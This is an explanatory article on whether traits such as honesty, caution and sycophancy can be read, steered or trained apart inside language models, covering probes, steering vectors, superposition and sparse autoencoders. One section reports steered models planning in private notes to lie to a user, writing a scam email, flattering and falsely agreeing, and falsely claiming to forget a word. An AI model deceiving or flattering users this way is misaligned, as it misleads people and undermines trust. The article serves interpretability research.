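# Can Behavioural Traits Such as Honesty, Caution and Helpfulness Be Separated Inside a Language Model?

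## What would it mean to separate two traits in one model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The assistant has traits, which are tendencies that show across many situations. People describe these traits with words for human character, such as honesty, caution, helpfulness, and sycophancy, which is the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to think.

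A language model produces every reply from a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody programs its traits in one by one. Honesty, caution and helpfulness could still be distinct within those weights, so that an engineer could read or change one without affecting the others. They might instead be entangled, so that changing one reliably changes another. The answer depends partly on what "separate" means, and researchers use several meanings that are easy to confuse.

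### Activations and directions

While a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer carries a running vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

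Those 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Much of the research on traits assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a property of the text, or of the reply the model is about to give, corresponds to a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims that people had been making under this name. The first is that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to measure a concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes a concept without changing others.

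Park and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, most of them about grammar or word meaning. For 26 of the 27, pairs of words that differed only in the concept lined up with a common direction. Adding a male-to-female vector after the words "Long live the" also made "queen" overtake "king" as the most likely next word, while the model's preference between "king" and "King" did not change. So gender and capitalisation were separable, at least at the last layer of one fairly small model.

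It is less clear how far this applies to traits. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists honesty, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal among the features for which researchers have reported linear representations. It also lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. So not every feature is a direction, and the weaker claim that some features are is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues recommend tying each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also note that the existing proofs, including those of Park and colleagues, cover only the final layer, whereas experimenters mostly get their clearest results in the middle layers, a difference nobody has yet explained well.

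### Reading a trait and steering it

The usual way to find a trait's direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects texts that show the trait and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average of h when the trait is present) − (average of h when it is absent)

Here h is the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version of the idea, with a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite. The two versions are otherwise identical, so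 most of what they share cancels in the subtraction.

Steering means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing it from them:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat whether people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model agreed enthusiastically when they added their sycophancy vector and advised against it when they subtracted the vector. On multiple-choice tests of the 13-billion-parameter version, adding a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the sycophancy vector in that test lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it.

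A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a property from a model's activations without changing them. A linear probe consists of a direction w, and its output is the dot product w·h, which is the sum of each entry of w multiplied by the matching entry of h. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

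Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### Four senses of "separable"

With these tools in hand, two traits could be separable in at least four senses:

- Readable apart: a probe can tell from the activations which of the two traits a text shows.
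- Geometrically distinct: the two directions point different ways.
- Steerable apart: adding one trait's direction changes that trait in the model's behaviour and leaves the other as it was.
- Trainable apart: further training can change one trait and leave the other as it was.

Each step down this list needs its own evidence. It is easy to move from one item to the next without that evidence, because an experimenter can use the same vector of 4,096 numbers as a probe, compute its cosine with another vector, and add it to the residual stream.

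A classifier can tell two traits apart even when their directions mostly overlap, because it needs only a small difference between them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) sorted the wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to medical exam questions into three kinds: missing knowledge, broken reasoning, and "overthinking", in which the model usually gets the question right but fails in a long chain of reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of failure 51.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, yet the difference-in-means directions for the three kinds had an average cosine similarity of 0.82. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, the directions were much further apart, with an average similarity of 0.34, but the classifier was slightly less accurate, at 46.9%.

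### Why a probe can read what the model does not use

A more basic problem with probes is that a property can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with small networks of a kind that predates today's language models. The researchers trained the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with the main verb in the past tense, which made tense useless for the task. Probes could still read tense from the networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started from. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%.

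These were toy systems by present standards, but the problem probably gets worse with scale. To predict all kinds of text well, a model must tell honest speakers from liars, whether or not its own replies are honest. A probe for honesty could detect that knowledge rather than anything about the model's own conduct. A probe can also detect whatever happens to accompany the property in its training examples. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts are disproportionately about men, a probe for French may partly detect whether a text is about men. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and that confirming a hypothesis requires an intervention.

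Even when the model does use the property, the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in the activations carries honesty plus some noise from the topic, and a second number carries only the topic noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, but changing the second number affects only the topic. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for reading and steering in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering with the best truthfulness probe, however, moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best probe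 steered about as well as the difference in means, so the gap depends on the property.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a mathematical reason to distinguish steering vectors from probes. Both are stored as lists of numbers, but they are different kinds of object. If we stretch an axis of the space tenfold, a steering vector's entry on that axis must be multiplied by ten to describe the same push, while a probe's entry must be divided by ten to give the same reading.

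In Liu's study of medical questions, a probe could distinguish overthinking from the model's other failures with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common label. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from its errors, on 1,273 questions, but accuracy hardly changed. Yet erasing the signal that the probe had detected lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Liu takes this as evidence that the signal shares its directions with the computation that produces correct answers.

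### What an angle does and does not settle

Suppose two traits each have a direction that works well for steering. Whether an engineer can change one trait without changing the other depends partly on how much the two directions overlap. We should expect some overlap if networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews this idea, which is called the superposition hypothesis.

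Let u be the honesty direction and v the caution direction at some layer, each of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If h is the vector of activations at that layer, the honesty reading is u·h and the caution reading is v·h. In two dimensions, for example, v could be (1, 0) and u could be (0.6, 0.8).

An engineer who wants more honesty adds 2u. The honesty reading goes up by 2. The caution reading goes up as well, by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, though nobody wanted more caution. To avoid this the engineer can subtract from u the part that lies along v. What remains, u − 0.6v, has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 brings it back to length one:

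u' = (u − 0.6v) / 0.8

In the picture, u' is (0, 1), at right angles to v. Adding 2u' changes the caution reading by 2 × (0.6 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0. It raises the honesty reading by 2 × (1 − 0.36) / 0.8 = 1.6, compared with 2 from the original push. Raising it by the full 2 takes 2.5u', which is a quarter longer than the original push. The extra length matters because Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degrade the text the model writes. The required length also grows quickly with the overlap, reaching about 2.3 times the original at a cosine of 0.9.

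This arithmetic describes readings at one layer and does not determine what the model goes on to write. The later layers are not linear, so they may turn the added honesty into caution. They may also make no use of the quantity that v·h measures. Perpendicular directions can therefore fail to act independently, and Liu cites a proof of this.

The angle between two directions is also a less reliable measurement than it seems. Park and colleagues showed that one can stretch the space at the final layer and make a matching change to the vectors that turn it into words without altering any of the model's predictions. This changes the angles between directions, so training alone does not determine them. A low cosine is also unremarkable, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.016 in size.

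Different directions can also have similar effects on behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. These vectors had low cosine similarity with a purpose-built sycophancy vector, but the selected roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as that vector did in one model and 98% as much in the other.

### From steering to training

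Even if an engineer found a steering vector that raised honesty without changing caution, training the model to be more honest could still change how cautious it is. Steering adds a vector at a chosen place in the network and leaves the weights unchanged. Training adjusts weights throughout the network in whatever way makes the example replies more likely, and every example reply shows more than one trait. Honest answers, for instance, also have a certain tone, length and readiness to admit doubt.

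A little direct evidence suggests that steering and fine-tuning behave differently even on a single trait. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat (trained it further) on the same multiple-choice questions that they had used to produce their steering vectors. For sycophancy, steering also changed the model's answers to open-ended questions, but fine-tuning did not. For refusal, adding the refusal vector to a model already fine-tuned to refuse made it refuse less. Both results concern the trait the researchers were trying to change, not side effects on other traits, so they are only a reason to be careful about using steering experiments to predict the effects of training.

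### Why it matters

Steering or further training that makes a model flatter its users less could also make it less helpful or more reckless, if these traits depend on some of the same mechanisms inside the model. A developer who tested only for flattery would miss these side effects.

Separable traits would make a model easy to repair but laborious to test. Suppose a model does well on a thorough test of honesty. If honesty and caution are entangled in a known and stable way, that result is also some evidence about caution, which would help, because nobody can test every trait in every situation. If the traits are separable, the result provides no evidence about caution, and each trait needs its own test.

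## Why would a network store several features in the same place?

One well-known explanation for why the directions for honesty and caution might overlap is that the network has too little room to keep all its features separate. Features are properties of the input or of the planned output that the network represents internally. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and far more features than that are useful for predicting all kinds of text. The network can hold more features if their directions overlap, but this causes some confusion between them. The amount of confusion depends mostly on how often the features occur together.

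### Polysemanticity and superposition

The idea grew out of the observation that a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Researchers who collect the inputs that excite a neuron most strongly often find no common theme. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the early language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

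The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This would explain why features share neurons, because a network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. Superposition and polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features, can each occur without the other, although people sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

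Suppose a network has just two features, a and b, and two neurons. Leaving the non-linear function aside, the neurons could compute

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But (n₁ + n₂)/√2 gives back a exactly, and (n₁ − n₂)/√2 gives back b. The two features do not interfere because their directions are perpendicular, though those directions do not line up with the individual neurons.

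Polysemanticity may also come from how neurons develop during training. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron had unrelated jobs. Cammarata argues that this kind of development, rather than superposition, explains most of the polysemanticity that remains in modern networks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that most neurons in a recent language model have one dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

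The opposite case, superposition without polysemantic neurons, could arise in the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could rotate that whole space, change the weights to match, and have an identical model. The stream's individual entries therefore have no special status and do not count as neurons, but the stream can still hold more features than it has dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects such compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Experimenters usually look for trait directions in the residual stream, where traits could overlap even if each neuron responded to only one feature.

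### The toy model

To see when superposition occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained networks so small that they could inspect every weight. The input is a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n features into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover the originals:

h = Wx

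x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, as a linear probe does, and gives a reading for each feature. The bias b adds an adjustable number to each reading, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. If feature j is active, it contributes Wᵢ·Wⱼ times its value to the reading for feature i. When i and j are different features, this contribution is interference, an error in the reading caused by overlap between their directions.

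Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, the squared error weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, this loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first term falls as more features get a direction of full length, and the second rises as directions overlap. With these two terms alone, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. The ReLU changes this because, when only one feature is active, it turns negative interference into zero, so that interference adds nothing to the loss. A negative bias can also push small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it too.

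Elhage and colleagues gave the network two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

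The shift from dropping features to packing them is abrupt, and the smallest possible case shows why. Two equally important features have to share a single number, and each is active with probability p. The network could drop one of them, or give them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It could also give them the same direction and store only their sum. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, found that this last solution is best when both features are important and frequently active. With the biases set to zero, the average loss works out as follows:

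| | Independent features | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one | p/3 | p/3 | p/3 |
| Opposite directions | p²/3 | p/3 | 0 |
| Same direction | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 | p/3 |

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active. Storing two features in opposite directions causes an error only when both are active, which happens with probability p² if they are independent and each is active with probability p. If each is active 5% of the time, opposite directions produce a twentieth as much error as dropping one. Storing only the sum produces less error than using opposite directions once p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. The two error curves cross at that point, so the best arrangement switches abruptly from opposite directions to the sum.

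### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, five directions of length one sit 72 degrees apart, like the points of a star. Number them 1 to 5 around the circle. The dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, and the dot product of two directions that are not neighbours is cos 144° = −0.81. The readings below follow from these two numbers, for features that are either off or active at a value of 1:

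| Active features | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature produces false readings of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. The bias and the ReLU remove all four errors. They also lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, which the trained networks offset with slightly longer directions. A feature active at less than 0.31 still reads as zero.

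When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network recovers the wrong feature. Feature 2, which is absent, gets a reading of 0.62, and the bias removes only half of that. Features 1 and 3, which are present, get readings of zero. No other way of reading h could fix this, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2, so the two numbers in h are the same as if feature 2 had been active alone at that strength.

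Packing therefore causes little interference only if features are rarely active together. In one of their pentagon experiments, Elhage and colleagues made each of the five features active 5% of the time. If the features are independent, two or more are active on only 2.3% of inputs. If each were active half the time, the figure would be 81%.

Larger spaces can hold more features with little overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but small overlaps still add up. If 300 features are active at equal strength along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, where the typical cosine is 0.016, the false reading for an absent feature is typically about 0.016 × √300, or 0.27, of a real signal. If 4,096 features are active, the false reading is typically about as large as a real signal.

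Real models may well operate in the sparse range. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues decomposed activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, into dictionaries of up to 34 million learned features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, though this figure is low partly because their method penalises activity.

Interference also affects computation. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and it did useful computation in superposition when the features were sparse enough. In a similar network, they found neurons where interference ran mostly one way. Such a neuron might have input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2 for the same features. The first feature disturbs the second with a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, while the second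 disturbs the first with a weight of only ¼ in size. Another neuron suppressed most of this interference. If something similar happens with traits, steering honesty could disturb caution even if steering caution did not affect honesty.

### Features that go together

Unlike the features discussed so far, traits are not independent. Honest replies, for example, may also tend to be careful. Elhage and colleagues tested correlated features, which were always active or inactive together, and anti-correlated features, where only one of a set could be active at a time.

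Training usually placed correlated features at right angles if there was room. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and features overlapped with those in the other set instead. When there was too little room for right angles, correlated features ended up side by side. The pentagon shows why this works. When neighbours 1 and 2 are active together, as in the last row of the table, the bias exactly cancels the interference. Anti-correlated features tended to point in opposite directions, which adds no error if they never occur together.

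With still less room for each feature, correlated features merged. The network then represented their sum, (a + b)/√2, and lost their difference, (a − b)/√2. Elhage and colleagues put three correlated pairs into two dimensions and varied how often the features were active. When features were active up to about 5% of the time, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair next to each other. As activity increased, one pair merged somewhere between 5 and 15%, a second between 15 and 20%, and all three had merged by 25 to 50%.

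A merged pair of features is much more entangled than an overlapping pair. Subtraction, as described earlier, can still separate two directions with a cosine of 0.6. If honesty and caution had merged, the activations at that point would encode only their combined amount, not the amount of each, so no probe or steering vector could separate them there.

### What this suggests about traits

Superposition works best for rare features. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models contain information about some of them, though they presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A network will almost never need two facts that rare at the same moment, so it can let their directions overlap with little interference. Elhage and colleagues did not study traits, so applying their results to honesty and caution is an inference.

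Honesty and caution bear on most of an assistant's replies, since almost any answer can be more or less truthful and more or less careful. The two would therefore interfere constantly if their directions overlapped much. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five pentagon features in their toy networks more frequent, the other four moved away from it, leaving it more room. A handful of frequent and important traits in a space of thousands of dimensions should therefore get nearly perpendicular directions. If honesty and caution are still entangled, a shortage of room is probably not the main reason.

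This argument has two weaknesses. First, a model learns most of its features before post-training, from text that mostly doesn't involve questions of honesty. Features related to honesty could be rare in that text, get packed together with other features as a result, and become frequent only once the model is used as an assistant. Second, honesty may consist of many narrow features, such as one for admitting a mistake and another for inventing a quotation, each rare enough to pack.

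The toy model is also much simpler than a language model. It only has to copy its input, and the researchers chose whether its features were independent or correlated. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect real networks to show superposition and a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but are much less sure about the geometry. The claim that frequent traits get perpendicular directions depends on that geometry.

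### Interference or learned association?

If changing honesty does change caution, there are at least two possible causes. One is interference, where the directions for the two traits overlap because the network lacks room to keep them separate, so pushing along one gives a false reading of the other. The other is an association the model learned because the two traits occur together in its training data. For example, a model might learn that people who admit uncertainty also tend to advise against risky actions. Unlike interference, which is an error that training leaves in place, such an association helps the model predict text.

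This difference suggests testing a connection by removing it and seeing whether the model's predictions get worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tried this on a small artificial network and found that a connection's effect on the loss predicts whether it belongs to the computation they had trained the network to perform. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, extended the approach to a one-layer transformer trained on text. They define interference weights as connections between interpretable parts of the model that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. They score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether it raises or lowers the loss.

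To test this for traits, researchers could cut the path from honesty to caution and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. The link is interference if the loss stays the same or falls, but if the loss rises, the model was using the link. Even then, a developer who wants an assistant to be honest without becoming more timid may not want the link.

Another clue is whether the features are ever active together in ordinary use. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Such connections are very unlikely to reflect an association in the data. This clue is less useful for honesty and caution, which probably come up together very often.

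Varying the strength of steering is another way to check whether a side effect comes from interference or from an association. In the pentagon, a feature active at its normal maximum of 1 has no effect on its neighbours after the bias. If steering raises it to 3, each neighbour gets a false reading of 3 × 0.31 = 0.93, of which 0.62 remains after the bias. A side effect that appears only under strong steering could therefore be interference that the network normally filters out. An association should also appear at ordinary strengths, in unsteered replies.

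This check assumes that a direction keeps its meaning as the push gets stronger, which is doubtful. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt set out to find such a vector, so the result doesn't show that trait directions usually behave this way. Still, a side effect that appears only at high strength could have causes other than overlap.

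Superposition is another reason not to rely on the angle between two directions. Elhage and colleagues warn that an input could have high cosine similarity to known examples of deceptive behaviour only because unrelated features overlap. Training also tends to give correlated features similar directions when space is limited, so two traits that occur together in the data could have overlapping directions even if the model doesn't use the link between them.

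Retraining would be a more decisive test. If honesty and caution are linked because they go together in the data, a model trained on text in which they vary independently should lose the link. If they are linked because the network lacks room, a wider network trained on the same text should have a weaker link. Both experiments are expensive for a large model. A wider network may also use the extra room for more features, which would complicate the second experiment. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition shrinks with scale.

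## Are the units inside real models clean or mixed?

Elhage and colleagues knew which features their toy networks had to store because they had chosen them, but nobody has a list of the features in a real model. Researchers first have to decide which units to look at, and then find out whether each unit has one job (clean) or several unrelated ones (mixed). A clean unit for flattery would be a natural place to measure flattery, or to reduce it without affecting anything else. For several years many researchers thought that neurons were too mixed for this and replaced them with units learned by a second network, but some of them changed their minds in late 2026.

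### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A well-known mixed neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who studied the classifier InceptionV1 with Chris Olah, recalls that almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In 2019 the two found a car detector that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing information about cars across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. This circuit was the original example of superposition.

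Neurons in language models looked no easier to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's study of a one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

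Even if neurons are mixed, other directions in the activations might be clean. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find such directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers also call these items features, but no one yet knows whether they match the features the model uses, so "learned features" is a safer name.

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million learned features. They ran the model on a large body of text and recorded the residual stream vector x at the middle layer. From x, the first half of the autoencoder computes a strength for each learned feature i:

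fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

This is a linear probe followed by a threshold, so most strengths are zero for any given token. The second half rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction dᵢ per feature, in proportion to its strength:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these directions and constants to reduce a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise make the penalty vanish by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

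The penalty lets the autoencoder recover more features than there are dimensions. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, an input with only feature 1 active gives a vector of length one along direction 1. The autoencoder could also build that vector from the neighbouring features 2 and 5, each at a strength of 1.62. The penalty would then be 3.24λ instead of λ, so training favours using feature 1 alone.

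Nobody specifies the learned features in advance, so researchers work out what each one stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They can then test their interpretation by clamping the feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value s while the model runs. Clamping replaces x with x + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ, so it is a form of steering along the feature's direction.

### Trait-like features in Claude 3 Sonnet

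Most of the learned features that Templeton and colleagues describe stand for things like cities, famous people and coding errors, but some look like traits. One responds to sycophantic praise, such as a toast to the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero". When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that the saying was an old one. Clamping this feature to five times its highest observed value made Claude call the user an unmatched genius and falsely accept that the saying was new. The change made the model less honest as well as more flattering, unless we count accepting the user's claim as part of the flattery.

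Clamping a feature for secrecy made the model plan, in its private notes, to lie to the user. Clamping a feature for scam emails made it write a scam email, which it normally refuses to do. To study dishonesty, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. It claimed to have done so, although a transformer cannot forget something that is still in its input. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty made it answer accurately, but so did clamping a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas.

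In one case, setting a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for that abuse. Whatever normally makes the model object to such language was evidently still working.

These results show that some learned features affect behaviour in the expected way, but they are individual replies that the researchers selected. We cannot tell from them how often each push works or what it does to other traits. The pushes are also far stronger than anything in normal use, and interference that the network usually filters out may get through at such strengths.

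It is also unclear whether these features describe the model's own conduct. The autoencoders were trained on ordinary text that included no conversations in the assistant's format, so the features may represent flatterers and liars in general, as the direction a probe finds can. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying.

### Where learned features go wrong

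The number of features that a sparse autoencoder learns for a concept depends on the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco with their smallest dictionary, two with the next and eleven with the largest, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. A larger dictionary might likewise split a feature for sycophantic praise into separate features for praise of poems, praise of business plans and so on, so counting learned features can't settle whether a trait is one thing or many.

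Even large dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary must have around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated in a test on ten million tokens.

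A subtler fault is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose the model represents flattery with a direction g, and flattery about poetry with g plus a second direction p, where g and p are at right angles and both have length one. For flattery about poetry, an accurate dictionary would use two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single feature pointing along g + p would use it at strength √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general flattery feature does not activate on flattery about poetry, so anyone using it to detect flattery would miss every such case.

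For the same reason, a sparse autoencoder could make two separate traits look entangled. If honesty and caution usually appear together, learning one feature for the combination gives a lower training loss than learning two, even if the model represents the traits as perpendicular directions. This follows from the loss function and is not an experimental result, but it is a reason to distrust a shared feature as evidence that two traits have merged.

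Learned features also leave out part of what the model computes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts text when the activations at one layer are replaced with a version rebuilt from the features. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. What the features miss may include things that matter for traits.

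Sparse autoencoders can produce convincing features even from a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights and got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Text has structure of its own, and some of it survives random processing, so a feature that responds neatly to apologies is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about apologising. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and compare such findings to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives, and a network with random weights is an obvious one.

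Steering is a harder test, because the feature has to change what the model does. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with difference-in-means directions calculated from the same few examples, and in most cases only the features steered the model as expected. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues with more examples per concept, difference in means instead steered two small Gemma 2 models better than features from sparse autoencoders did. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked better than either. Learned features may therefore steer better only when a researcher has very few examples.

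### Features that predict traits better than they steer them

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) shows how wide the gap between reading a trait and steering it can be in a larger model. Yap trained nine sparse autoencoders on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, and studied five traits of a model acting as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and "risk calibration". Risk calibration covers trying new approaches, going beyond the task as given and tolerating uncertainty, so it is roughly the opposite of caution.

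For each trait, Yap trained a probe on the strengths of the learned features. The probe gives each feature i a weight wᵢ, and adding up the features' directions in proportion to these weights gives a steering vector:

v = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ

Yap then ran the model on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

The probes for risk calibration and tool use came from the same autoencoder, and each explained about 79% of the variation between examples with and without the trait. Their vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.02. At its best setting, the tool-use vector raised the number of tool calls per task from 1.34 to 4.26, most of them web searches. The risk vector mainly made the model do less. Even at the vector's best setting, the model made no tool calls in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering.

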